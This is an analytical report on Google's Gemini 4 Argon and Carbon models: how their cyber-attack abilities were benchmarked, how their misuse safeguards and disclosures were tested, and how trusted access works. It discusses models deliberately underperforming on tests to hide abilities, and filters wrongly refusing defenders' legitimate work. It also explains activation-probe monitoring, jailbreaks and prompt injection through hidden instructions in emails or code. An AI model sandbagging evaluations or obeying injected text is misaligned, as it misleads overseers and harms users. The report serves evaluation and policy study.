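Elicitation refers to testers' efforts to draw out a model's best performance, such as giving it more time. When Wang and colleagues extended the ExploitGym limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits, while the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Short tests can therefore underrate strong models more than weak ones.

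Scores also depend on the instructions a model is given. Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early on ExploitGym because it had concluded that the flaw wasn't exploitable. Better prompting might have raised its very low score, so part of the apparent jump in scores from that model to Argon could reflect greater persistence. That persistence would still help an attacker, at least if Argon persists without special prompting.

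On SEC-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 hit the 90-minute time limit on 208 of the 344 tasks. It solved 22.3% of all the Chrome tasks, but 61.1% of those it finished. The ones it finished were probably easier, so more time wouldn't have raised its score to 61.1%, but the time limit was part of the reason it ranked low.

A capability score is best read as a minimum. Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt per task and supplied no specialised hacking tools, but a well-funded criminal group could buy more computing time, build better tools and try again. Google had good reason to seek the highest scores it could get for Carbon on the public benchmarks, because it used them to promote the model. In a safety assessment the incentive can be the opposite, because a weak result makes a release easier to justify.

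A model that recognised it was being tested might also do badly on purpose, to hide an ability that would lead its developers to restrict it. The contents page of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" under CBRN risks, but none under cyber. Google may have dealt with the question in the cyber chapter's section on elicitation or in the report's separate assessment of Argon's alignment. The missing heading doesn't show that Google skipped the check, but it isn't a good sign when the neighbouring chapter, also on misuse, has one.

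The possibility that a model was holding back hardly matters for the simulated attacks, because a model that scored 12 out of 12 couldn't have held back much. It matters more for ExploitGym, where Argon failed 58% of the tasks and Carbon failed 45%. Some of those failures could in principle be deliberate, although there is no evidence that any were.

### The missing defenders

Critics of cyber benchmarks often point out that nobody is defending the target. In ExploitGym, a model that crashes the target can have it reset and try again. On a company's network, a crashing server may set off an alarm, and the security team can block the attacker, change the passwords and fix the hole. Google tests whether a model can stay hidden, but this doesn't measure how well it would do against people who respond.

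If Argon needed dozens of attempts to complete each simulated attack, a real security team would have had dozens of chances to notice. Attacks with many stages are especially likely to be detected, because defenders need to catch only one stage. This is a serious objection to reading 12 out of 12 as a forecast.

The absence of active defenders is a much weaker objection to the ExploitGym results, because ExploitGym measures exploit development. An attacker can download the same browser or operating system as the victim, build the exploit on a private computer and crash that computer as often as necessary. Defenders can't see or interfere with this work, though they may still stop the finished exploit.

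Many organisations also have no one watching their networks at night, and attackers can choose their victims. Even if good security teams stopped 95% of attacks, a criminal who used an AI model to attack 100 companies could expect to get into five. A model that makes attacks easy to repeat can therefore be dangerous even if most attempts fail.

Some evidence suggests that the skills carry over to real systems. According to Kovacs, Google says Argon found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. While building and running SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues found three real vulnerabilities in browser engines, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. These examples involve finding flaws, which is easier than exploiting them. But according to the newsletter writer kenhuangus, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym caused a real security breach.

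None of these cases shows how often the model would succeed against an alert security team. Google could estimate that rate by adding defenders to its simulated attacks and letting them cut off the model's access when they spotted it. This would probably also make the challenges hard enough to distinguish Carbon's abilities from Argon's.

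## How the safeguards against misuse were tested

Carbon's benchmark scores come from a model with its guardrails off, while the public version has several layers of safeguards. Carbon's safeguards build on Argon's, and most of what Google has explained about these layers concerns Argon, so Argon's safeguards are the best guide to how Carbon's work. Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon covers four layers: training the model to refuse, checks that run while it answers, monitoring after launch, and action against the accounts of people who misuse it.

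### What each layer can stop

Google trains Argon to decline harmful requests. In Google's internal tests, the model refused to write exploit code, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report from October 2026. A well-trained model can also give partial help, such as explaining the parcel locker flaw and writing the patch without listing the steps that open the door. But the model has to judge a request almost entirely from the conversation, and a thief can use the same words as a locker company. A jailbreak can also deceive the model, so the safeguards can't all depend on the model's own judgement.

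The next layer works while Argon is answering. Punto Informatico describes three real-time checks. The first analyses the request together with the rest of the conversation. The second uses internal components to detect harmful inputs that look harmless. The third follows the model's reasoning and breaks off a conversation that becomes problematic. (Google uses a separate tool to watch the reasoning for behaviour its developers didn't intend.)

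The internal components are probably activation probes, which Google researchers describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that learns which patterns in those numbers go with harmful requests. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. Probes need little extra computation because the main model has already produced the activations. Having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the computation.

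Real-time checks can stop a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the model. But like the model, they have to infer a user's purpose from text. A check on one conversation also can't detect a pattern that appears only across many conversations.

Monitoring after launch can reveal such patterns, along with jailbreaks that nobody foresaw, but it may work too late. If Google discovers that Argon has written an exploit for someone, it can fix the safeguards to prevent a repeat, but that person will still have the exploit.

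Google can also suspend the user's account. Suspension hurts a company whose business depends on Gemini far more than a criminal who can open another account. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of the safety research group FAR.AI suggests a minimum deposit, which would make each new account expensive without requiring users to prove their identity.

Google gave trusted defenders Argon without its cyber guardrails, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026), so these layers matter most for the general public.

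### Coverage and robustness

Google tested Argon's misuse safeguards in two ways. Coverage tests measure whether the safeguards catch harmful requests. Adversarial robustness tests measure whether they still work against jailbreaks, which Google grades by severity. Google DeepMind ran both kinds of test for cyber misuse, separately from its tests for chemical and biological weapons.

Punto Informatico reports, as its main cyber finding, that Argon refuses to write exploit code. It gives no percentage, and it mentions an improvement over earlier models only for CBRN requests. This supports the conclusion that Argon normally refuses direct requests for exploits, but it doesn't establish how often the safeguards fail or whether Argon's cyber safeguards are better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

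Even a precise coverage rate would depend heavily on the requests in the test. Requests that state a criminal purpose are easy to refuse, but requests that an attacker and a defender would word the same way are difficult to judge. A test with few of these difficult requests could produce a high rate even if the safeguards handled them badly.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers identify the steps that most hold attackers back and concentrate on preventing the model from helping with them. A rough calculation from the benchmark scores suggests that Argon's bottleneck was exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Refusing to build exploits is therefore sensible, because it withholds much of the help an attacker would want while leaving defenders free to find and patch flaws.

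The number of successful jailbreaks is a poor measure of robustness without their severity. A jailbreak might get the model to explain an attack that is already in textbooks, or to write a working exploit for an unpatched browser. A useful scale would also measure how reliably a jailbreak works, how much skill it takes, and whether it makes the model's answers worse. AI companies have not agreed on such a scale, so a jailbreak that one company rates as severe might get a lower rating from another. Anthropic published an early draft of its own scale when it made Claude Fable 5 available again.

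Testers who put in too little effort underestimate a model's capabilities and overestimate its safeguards, and both errors make a release seem safer than it is. A robustness result is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because a larger or more patient team might find jailbreaks that the testers missed.

Whether Google tested the layers together also matters, because a jailbreak that works on the model may also work on a filter that reads the same text. Two layers would then protect little better than one, and separate tests of each layer would not show this.

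Argon's record on biological weapons is poor evidence about its cyber safeguards, which need their own tests. According to Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI found that Gemini models were notably robust against biological misuse but much weaker against chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosives misuse. Gleave attributes this partly to companies having started with biology and focused their voluntary commitments on it.

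Misuse is also harder to block in cyber than in biology. In biology, a company can block many harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones without inconveniencing many customers much. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, for example, Anthropic's system treated it as a biology question and switched to a less capable model. The same approach would ruin a coding assistant. Gleave points out that writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder on a computer, is not very different from writing a driver, ordinary software that lets an operating system control a device.

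### The cost of wrongful refusals

An example with invented numbers shows how a filter can block many requests from honest defenders. Suppose a model receives 10,000 cyber requests, of which 1% are malicious, and the filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and 198 legitimate ones.

| Invented example | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
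|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 198 | 9,702 |
| Total | 10,000 | 293 | 9,707 |

Only 95 of the 293 blocked requests, or about a third, are malicious. The filter blocks a small share of honest requests, but there are 99 times as many of them as malicious ones. If only one request in 1,000 were malicious, about 95% of the requests the same filter blocked would be honest.

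Security teams would get a disproportionate share of the 198 wrongful refusals, because a hospital's security team writes things that look like attacks every day, while someone building a web page rarely does. Suppose 500 of the honest requests come from security teams, and those teams get 150 of the wrongful refusals. The filter then blocks 30% of their requests but only about 0.5% of everyone else's. The 2% average wouldn't show this difference, so a company that wants to know how much its safeguards hinder defenders has to measure defenders separately.

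Wrongful refusals are a bigger problem in long tasks. If an agent needs 50 steps to investigate a bug and the filter has an independent 2% chance of stopping each one, the agent has only a 36% chance of finishing without interruption. Real errors would probably cluster in certain kinds of task, leaving most jobs untouched and making some almost impossible. Carbon's main selling point is that it can work on a problem for days, so a rate of wrongful refusal that is tolerable in a chat could be a serious nuisance in such long tasks.

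Google could make the filter stricter, but it might then refuse many more legitimate requests for each extra malicious one it caught. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are malicious, and a lower threshold raises the catch rate from 95% to 99% and the wrongful refusal rate from 2% to 6%. The filter would stop four more malicious requests and 396 more legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile if one of the four would have shut down a hospital, but not if all four came from teenagers copying an old attack. The right threshold depends on the potential harm, so it makes sense to be stricter about exploits for widely used software than about questions on how a known attack works.

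Counting only the five malicious requests that get through understates the danger, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success and Google closed an account after three blocked requests, an attacker would have a 14% chance of succeeding with one account and a 54% chance with five. Raising the price of a new account would help. But a defender who sent 200 honest requests would expect about four wrongful refusals, enough to lose the account under the same rule. Google would need a way to distinguish a persistent attacker from a busy security engineer before closing an account.

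Some security experts think the problem is not only where to set the threshold. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, argued that the requests at issue in a dispute over the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable were defensive, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs and checking patches (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The argument is convincing for the everyday work of finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix, but weaker for complete exploits. To check a patch, an engineer often needs only an input that crashed the program before the fix, and a model can supply one without showing how to take over the computer. Refusing every exploit would still hinder some defensive work, since Google's own cloud team needed proofs of concept from Carbon to show that two bugs were critical.

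### What changed for Carbon

Pogorelec reports that when Google announced Carbon on 28 October, it planned to gather feedback and refine the safeguards before opening the model to developers, businesses and consumers.

Google opened it on 10 November. Newzroom dot Africa's account of that day's announcement describes benchmarks, prices and security projects in some detail but mentions no change to the safeguards. Google may well have refined them without describing the changes.

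Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 page and the press accounts of the two announcements give no results for Carbon with its misuse safeguards on. They don't include a coverage rate, a jailbreak result or a rate of wrongful refusals.

Some of Argon's layers of safeguards probably transfer to Carbon better than others. Google can monitor and suspend accounts in much the same way whichever model they use, and a filter that reads only the user's text should work about as well with Carbon. The model's own refusals are less certain to transfer, because further training can change how a model responds to borderline requests. Activation probes are the least certain to transfer, because they are trained on the internal numbers of the particular model they monitor. If Carbon's internals differ much from Argon's, Google would have had to retrain the probes or at least test them again.

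Thirteen days is enough time to adjust thresholds and repair particular gaps, but probably not to build a new kind of safeguard. Gleave estimates that safeguards need about a year of repeated improvement before they are ready for general use. If the defenders had lighter safeguards, as Argon's first users did, they had little reason to attempt jailbreaks, and Google would have learned little about robustness from their work. Google could still have learned about wrongful refusals by running the public filters silently on the defenders' requests and counting how many the filters would have blocked.

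Google could fill much of the gap by rerunning the public benchmarks on the version of Carbon that customers get. If the safeguards work, its ExploitGym score should fall from 54.8% to near zero, much as GPT-5.5's did with OpenAI's default filters on. Carbon's patching score on CWE-bench should stay close to 71.0%, and any large fall would directly measure how much the safeguards hinder defenders. Google would need a separate test to measure how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

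### Prompt injection

Google published one strong result for a protection in Carbon, but it concerns indirect prompt injection rather than misuse. Pogorelec reports that no attack succeeded against Carbon on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, while 0.7% succeeded against Argon.

Misuse is an attack by the user, unlike prompt injection, in which a third party attacks the user. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduces prompt injection with the example of a user who asks an AI agent to summarise recent emails. If one of the emails contains hidden instructions to forward private documents, a vulnerable agent may follow them.

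Protection against prompt injection differs from protection against misuse because the dangers are different. The injected instruction may be harmless in itself, since people ask their assistants to forward documents all the time, so a filter for harmful requests could easily let it through. It is dangerous because it didn't come from the user. To resist prompt injection, a model has to tell its user's instructions apart from text it merely reads. That ability doesn't stop a criminal who asks for an exploit directly, so Carbon's 0.0% doesn't measure how often it refuses such requests.

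The result still matters for security work because defenders use models like Carbon to examine code they don't trust, and an attacker who expects this can plant instructions in that code. An agent that followed those instructions might ignore a flaw or leak the defender's passwords.

The strength of the evidence that Carbon is better than Argon depends on the number of attacks in the test. If there were 100 independent attacks, a model with Argon's true attack success rate of 0.7% would resist all of them about half the time, so a perfect score would be weak evidence of improvement. With 1,000 such attacks, it would do so less than once in 1,000 tests, and the improvement would almost certainly be real. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A fixed set of attacks also can't represent attackers who study a released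 model and design new injections for it.

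## What Google disclosed and what outsiders could check

Google's published safety evidence on Gemini 4 is mostly about Argon, and most of it came out on 13 October 2026. For Carbon, Google appears to have published only announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What Google published | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 October | Argon | Launch announcement | Selected defenders |
| 13 October | Argon | Model card, safety report and a post on safety | Paying users too |
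| 28 October | Carbon | Launch post | Selected defenders |
| 10 November | Carbon | A general post and one for developers | Developers, businesses and AI Ultra subscribers too |

Google's report on Argon is at least 92 pages long. Its cyber chapter is seven pages, the shortest of the three on misuse. The CBRN chapter is 12 pages, and the chapter on harmful manipulation (using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour) is 15. Only about two of the cyber pages assess Argon against the CCL that Google couldn't rule out, while the same step takes about 11 pages in the manipulation chapter. Two pages leave little room to explain how each simulated attack went, although page counts are a crude measure and a score of 12 out of 12 doesn't take long to report.

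### Carbon's missing model card

In early November, Google DeepMind's index of model cards had a row for Argon but none for Carbon. Google had treated Argon much the same way. Kovacs reported on 1 October that defenders were getting Argon, at least 12 days before the date on its card. The index also has no row for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, Google's security model from July. Google seems not to give every restricted model its own card, or at least not straight away.

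The dates in the index can show when Google last updated a card rather than when it first published it. The index gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google first published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. Argon's card could in principle also be older than 13 October, although Dragan and Popa's post on the model's safety came out that day.

Google's pattern with Argon suggested that it would publish Carbon's card with the wider release on 10 November. Google published two posts that day, a general one by Kavukcuoglu and a short one for developers. Newzroom dot Africa's account of the announcement mentions neither a card nor a safety report, and neither has been found since. Google could have added a card to its website without announcing it, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that Carbon went on sale without one.

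The gap may exist because Google regards the Argon report as covering the whole Gemini 4 family. In April 2025, Google planned to publish a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", with separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, though it may no longer follow that plan.

One report per family makes sense when the first model is also the most dangerous, because its results set an upper limit for the others. Google released the Gemini 4 models in the opposite order, so the Argon report can't set that limit for Carbon. Google could provide much of the missing information by adding a few pages to Argon's card. When it updated the Gemini 2.5 Pro card in May 2025, Google said it might add new evaluations to a card as a model improved.

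### Disclosure, testing and replication

Disclosure means Google tells the public what it did and found. Independent testing means someone outside Google examines the model with tests of their own choosing. Replication means someone else repeats Google's test under the same conditions and gets about the same answer. A company can disclose a great deal without anyone checking it, and even thorough outside testing can go unpublished.

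Carbon's scores on the three outside cybersecurity benchmarks are disclosure because, as Constantin reports, Google ran the tests itself.

Google both supplied and ran the tests behind some of the other claims. Pogorelec reports that Carbon led benchmark tests of web penetration testing, which means probing websites for weaknesses an attacker could use. That result came from Wiz, which Google owns. Google's Chrome team found Carbon more than ten times better at writing high-quality patches than another lab's large model, but Google didn't name the lab. A tenfold gap could mean 80% against 8%, or 10% against 1%, which would be very different achievements.

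According to Newzroom dot Africa, Google reported 100% recall in scanning and 95% precision in triage with Carbon in Project Fortify, its internal system for finding, sorting and fixing flaws. Recall is the share of the real flaws in a test that the scan catches. Precision is the share of the flaws the system confirms that are real. The figures are easy to misread because they describe different stages. A scan that flagged every line of code would also have perfect recall, and triage might then discard some real flaws along with the false alarms. To judge the whole system, an outsider would need to know what share of the real flaws survived both stages and how many flaws were in the test.

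Outside tests can complicate a company's account even when both are accurate. Google reported that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge, meaning that it more often gave false answers as if they were true. The tests probably measured different things, since one model can make fewer unsupported claims than another when given documents but more when answering from memory.

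An outside attempt to replicate the ExploitGym score would be informative because chance alone would rarely separate two identical runs by more than about five percentage points. A score of 40%, for example, would be strong evidence that something differed from Google's run, which scored 54.8%.

Ordinary customers can't make this comparison, because they have only the version with guardrails. Even someone with an unguarded copy would need the test settings, which Google's table of scores leaves out.

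Customers could test the guardrails themselves after 10 November. But a researcher who sends hundreds of requests for working exploits looks like an attacker, and Google can suspend the account. Serious outside tests therefore need Google's permission, or a public promise that it won't punish people who test in good faith.

A few of the claims about Carbon should become easier to check with time. When Google finishes responsible disclosure of the two bugs that Carbon helped it reclassify as critical, engineers can examine them without using the model. If Google publishes the full formal security proofs for Signal's code, anyone with the right software can check them, whether a person or a model wrote them.

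### Who tested Argon and Carbon

Google's report on Argon has an overview of independent external safety testing, and each of the three misuse chapters has a section on it. In the cyber chapter, that section starts on page 38 and the conclusions start on page 39, so it is at most two pages long.

The value of this testing depends on who did it and what Google let them do. A team that had the unguarded model for a month and could publish whatever it found would provide much stronger evidence than an equally skilled team that had the public version for two days and reported only to Google. Press coverage of Argon focused on Google's own results and its offer to defenders, so the outside testers got little attention.

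The main known outside check on Carbon is the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Kavukcuoglu wrote on 28 October that Google was taking part. Neither Google nor the government appears to have published which officials tested Carbon, how long they had, whether the guardrails were off or what they found. It is also unclear which release the testing was meant to precede. Google still described its participation in the present tense when it announced access for the first defenders, so some of the testing may have continued until the wider release in November.

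The public knows only that Google took part in the private government testing, not whether the model passed. Such testing can still make a model safer, because government experts may know secret attack methods and Google could fix a weakness they found without announcing it. Google also deserves some credit for joining a voluntary process.

Carbon received some independent testing despite the restriction to defenders. Franzen's article, published on launch day, included the model's score from Artificial Analysis. Ordinary customers had no access at that point, so Google had presumably let the firm test Carbon in advance. Google could have given a specialist in cyber attacks the same opportunity, and may have done so, but no independent score for Carbon's attack skills seems to have been published alongside Artificial Analysis's general ranking.

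Outside testers can publish useful findings about dangerous models, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Google's release pace makes this harder. It announced Carbon 15 days after it published the Argon report, and Gemini 4 Neon was out by 18 November, eight days after Carbon's general release. An outside team that needed a month to study Carbon would have finished after Google had released another model. Its results would still be useful to people who used Carbon, but too late to influence the decision to release it.

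### The critics' case

When Google released Gemini 3, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote, "I do not understand why external testing institutions are not named." He hoped that the testers were reputable and perhaps included government AI security institutes, but he could not verify this. He proposed that on release day, known testers confirm Google's basic facts and that they had found nothing alarming enough to justify a delay. Their full reports could follow later.

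Asking for a short statement signed by the testers seems reasonable, and providing one would take little effort. It wouldn't show how good the tests were, but it would let readers ask the testers. A tester could also refuse to sign if Google had described the findings too favorably. The complaint was about Gemini 3, so it is evidence of Google's past practice but doesn't settle how well Google identified Argon's testers.

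Replication is a more serious problem for the Gemini 4 models. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber CCL, largely because of simulated attacks that Google designed with a partner and ran itself. No outside team appears to have published a replication. This matters less than usual because Google reported a worrying result and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. It would matter much more if Google later used similar private tests to argue that Carbon was below the level.

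Critics can also point to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke commitments Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called its information on safety evaluations "meager". A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", and Google promised a fuller report when it made the model family generally available.

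Google has put a leading model into public use before publishing its safety documents, but that precedent doesn't establish that this is its normal practice. Google published Argon's card and report on the day paying users got the model, a clear improvement. If Carbon went on general sale without a card, Google went back to releasing a model before its safety documents less than a month later, this time with a model stronger at cyber attack.

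Broader judgements of Google's openness are less useful here. The *Google Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models in December 2025, scored the company item by item. For example, Google scored zero on disclosing the main sources of user data in its training, which is a fair criticism of its openness about data but has no bearing on whether Carbon's cyber tests were sound.

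Google also did little to publicize version 3.1 of its safety framework. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google was the third leading AI company to adopt such a framework, in May 2024, and version 3.1 was the only version it published without a press release. Google added a note to an older post about the framework, so it didn't hide the change. But version 3.1 introduced TCLs and raised the recommended security for models at the cyber CCL, so outsiders had good reason to want a proper announcement.

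### Google's possible replies

Secrecy is easier to justify in cybersecurity than in most areas. If Google published its simulated attacks in full, criminals could learn from them, and later models might be trained on the solutions, which would invalidate the tests. Publishing a detailed account of successful jailbreaks would be worse, because readers could copy them.

These are good reasons to withhold the tasks, the exploits and the wording of the jailbreaks. The same reasons don't apply to the names of the testing organisations, the number of hours they had or whether the guardrails were off. They are also weak reasons to withhold aggregate figures, such as the share of harmful requests Carbon refuses. An attacker might learn from a very low refusal rate that Carbon was worth trying, but could learn the same from an afternoon of experiments.

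Google's plan to refine Carbon's safeguards before the wider release also justifies delaying the safeguard results by 13 days, but it doesn't explain why customers should still lack them after that release. Any safeguard test from 28 October might have been out of date by 10 November, and publishing it could have misled customers about the product they would eventually get. Carbon's capability results were less likely to change in the meantime, and Google published the favourable ones at once.

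Google now publishes much more than it used to. Comparing the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Argon report, which has at least 92 pages, exaggerates the change because they are different kinds of document. But the Argon report has separate sections on threat models, elicitation, outside testing, coverage and jailbreaks, which are the right subjects for judging cyber risk. The improvement helps Google's reputation in general, but the Argon report can't provide results for Carbon, which came out two weeks later.

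### Does access for defenders count as a release?

Google's obligations on 28 October depended partly on whether giving a model to selected defenders counts as releasing it. Under Google DeepMind's framework, this matters mainly for risk assessment, which Google may skip for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Carbon's first users fit this exception only partly, because Google chose them for their trustworthiness but wanted them to defend real software as well as test the model.

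The five steps in the framework's risk process don't include publication. Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that its safety reports contain "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" and that its model cards contain summaries. Readers can therefore expect a model like Carbon to have these documents, but the page sets no deadline for publishing them.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could also have required Google to report on Carbon. Whether they did, and by what date, depends on how they define a release. A rule covering any supply of a model to outside organisations for their own use would apply from the day the first defenders got Carbon, while one covering only sales to the general public would apply 13 days later. An exemption for people evaluating a model might cover some of the defenders,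 but probably not a security team that spent those days looking for bugs in its own products.

As with the risk assessment, it could also matter whether Carbon is a new model or a version of Argon. If it is a version of Argon, Google could argue that it had already reported on the model in October. That argument would be hard to accept for cyber risk, because Carbon is better than Argon at building exploits.

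A company that has to report to a regulator doesn't always have to publish the full report. It might give the public only a summary or nothing, so the lack of a public report on Carbon doesn't show that Google broke a rule. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for company safety frameworks that links to the safety section of the EU code. The template has headings for reports on individual models, updates to those reports and independent external assessors. A company that used it would at least have to decide whether a model like Carbon needed a new report or an update to the old one. The template is only guidance, and it can't settle what the code requires.

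The dispute over defenders' access concerns only 13 days, because from 10 November members of the public could buy access to Carbon, which is a release in any ordinary sense.

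## Trusted access through the Fairwind Program

Google controlled early access to Carbon through its Fairwind Program, a trusted access scheme. Such schemes give vetted users models or abilities that a company's other customers don't get. Carbon is now on general sale, but Fairwind still matters because its partners can use a separate version that Google labels "cyber-permissive".

### From a small security model to Carbon

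Fairwind grew out of a pilot that Google announced on 21 July 2026 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google made this model by further training 3.5 Flash, a small and fast general model, to find, confirm and patch flaws in code. Popa and Flynn wrote that only governments and trusted partners would get it, and only through CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing such flaws.

CodeMender supplies the tools and workflow around a model. Its three main commands are `find`, `verify` and `fix`, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). In the parcel locker example, `find` would flag the missing check, `verify` would try to show that an old code still opens a door, and `fix` would add the missing line and test that the software still builds. Because 3.5 Flash Cyber is cheap to run, CodeMender can call it up to five times and combine the results in one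 report. In a test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues, while ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 in the same number of runs.

Although the model was small, Google's cloud researchers used it to find a memory flaw in a sensitive Google service. The model then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard defences.

Google launched Fairwind on 2 September with a newer specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that the model scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of spotting flaws in C and C++ code, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) presents the small model as an alternative to frontier models, which could be expensive to run and hard to control across a company's code, and to small open-weight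 models, which might struggle with complicated fixes.

Within a month, Google was giving partners a large frontier model anyway: Argon, which made Carbon the second general model in the programme. Google probably changed course because the general models had overtaken the specialist. Zorz reports that Argon beat 3.8 Flash Cyber in a Wiz test in which the models probed live web systems without seeing the source code.

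| Model | Kind | Restricted access in 2026 | General release in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Security | Pilot announced 21 July | Not at launch |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Security | 2 September | Not at launch |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | By 1 October | 13 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 28 October | 10 November |
| Gemini 4 Neon | General | Cyber version on 23 November | 18 November |

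Google can keep a specialised security model restricted for as long as it likes, because few customers outside security need it. Carbon also does legal, financial and scientific work, and Google wants to sell it to everyone. So Google had to either drop the restriction after a while or split the model into two versions, and it did both.

### Who can join

Flynn lists three groups that get priority: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and technology platforms whose software many other organisations depend on. Google already had more than 650 partners when it launched the programme.

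Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Those that aren't yet customers get a link to Google Cloud sign-up instructions. Google then runs a background check on each organisation to verify its security history and review its "record of ethical operations".

Google promises to respond to eligible partners "who meet our criteria", but it appears not to have published the criteria. It isn't clear what past conduct would disqualify an applicant, how small an organisation can be, which countries are eligible, or whether applicants can appeal. Some vagueness is defensible because a detailed checklist would help a front company prepare its application, but that doesn't justify withholding the list of eligible countries or the rules on appeals. Without basic criteria, an honest applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether Google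 has rejected the application on its merits or hasn't reached it yet.

Partners may use the models on dual-use tasks for defensive or academic research purposes. Google's examples are authorised threat simulation (testing a system by attacking it with permission), reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from the finished product) and malware analysis. Only a partner's internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing staff may have access. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the permission for academic research, because a university's security researchers usually don't work in the team that protects its network.

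Any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender with publicly available models, which have included Carbon since 11 November. The public tool also includes the step that tries to prove a flaw. Fairwind partners get the same tool with a model that should refuse fewer security tasks.

### How Google and its partners monitor use

Each member of a partner's team must log in individually with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, such as a physical security key. The partner must track which employees have access and how they use it, and may not share or resell that access.

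Google's own monitoring of partners is less clear. For models outside its "Frontier" and "Advanced AI" categories, Google Cloud's rules allow authorised staff to read prompts that the system flags and ask the customer to explain them. Google may suspend a customer for severe or repeated abuse. These rules are only a rough guide to how Google treats Fairwind partners, because it has a separate process for its frontier models and the cyber version of Neon comes under different contract terms from the public version.

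*Gemini 4 Carbon: erst für Cyber-Verteidiger* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, reports that partners using a model directly as a managed service can also ask for zero data retention, which means Google doesn't keep their data. A hospital has good reason to want this, because a stored conversation about its unpatched flaws would be valuable to a thief. But if Google doesn't keep the prompts, it can't go back through them after discovering a new kind of misuse, though checks that run while the model is answering could still work.

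Google is less flexible about data retention for some other powerful models on its platform. Under Google Cloud's *abuse monitoring* rules, zero data retention may not be possible with some "Advanced AI" features, a category that includes every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

Google also can't freely train its safeguards on what defenders type, because Google Cloud promises in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* not to train models on customers' data without their permission. Google's plan to refine Carbon's safeguards with early feedback therefore probably depended on partners choosing to report problems.

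### A head start or a separate version

Early access gives defenders an advantage only until the public gets the same model. If the company instead gives vetted users a separate version, their advantage has no set end date, so whom the company admits matters for as long as it offers that version.

When the defenders' head start on Carbon ended on 10 November, Google Cloud listed two versions of the model, one for general use and one called Gemini 4 Carbon for cyber, which requires Fairwind approval. Google gave the first defenders to use Argon a version without cyber guardrails. It hasn't said how many of the guardrails it removed from Carbon for cyber, though the "permissive" label suggests a similar approach.

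Neon was released in a different order. Its public version reached Google Cloud on 18 November, five days before its cyber version, so defenders on that platform got a separate version but no head start. If Google continues this way, Carbon's staged release may prove temporary, and separate public and cyber versions may become the company's lasting approach.

Anthropic uses separate versions too. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and said in its announcement that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all customers, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic also limited an earlier Mythos model, with looser safeguards, to partners in a scheme called Project Glasswing.

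Anthropic also has an intermediate option. Its Cyber Verification Program lets verified organisations use certain Claude models, including Opus 5, for legitimate security work, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud's documentation is inconsistent about whether customers can use the programme on its platform.

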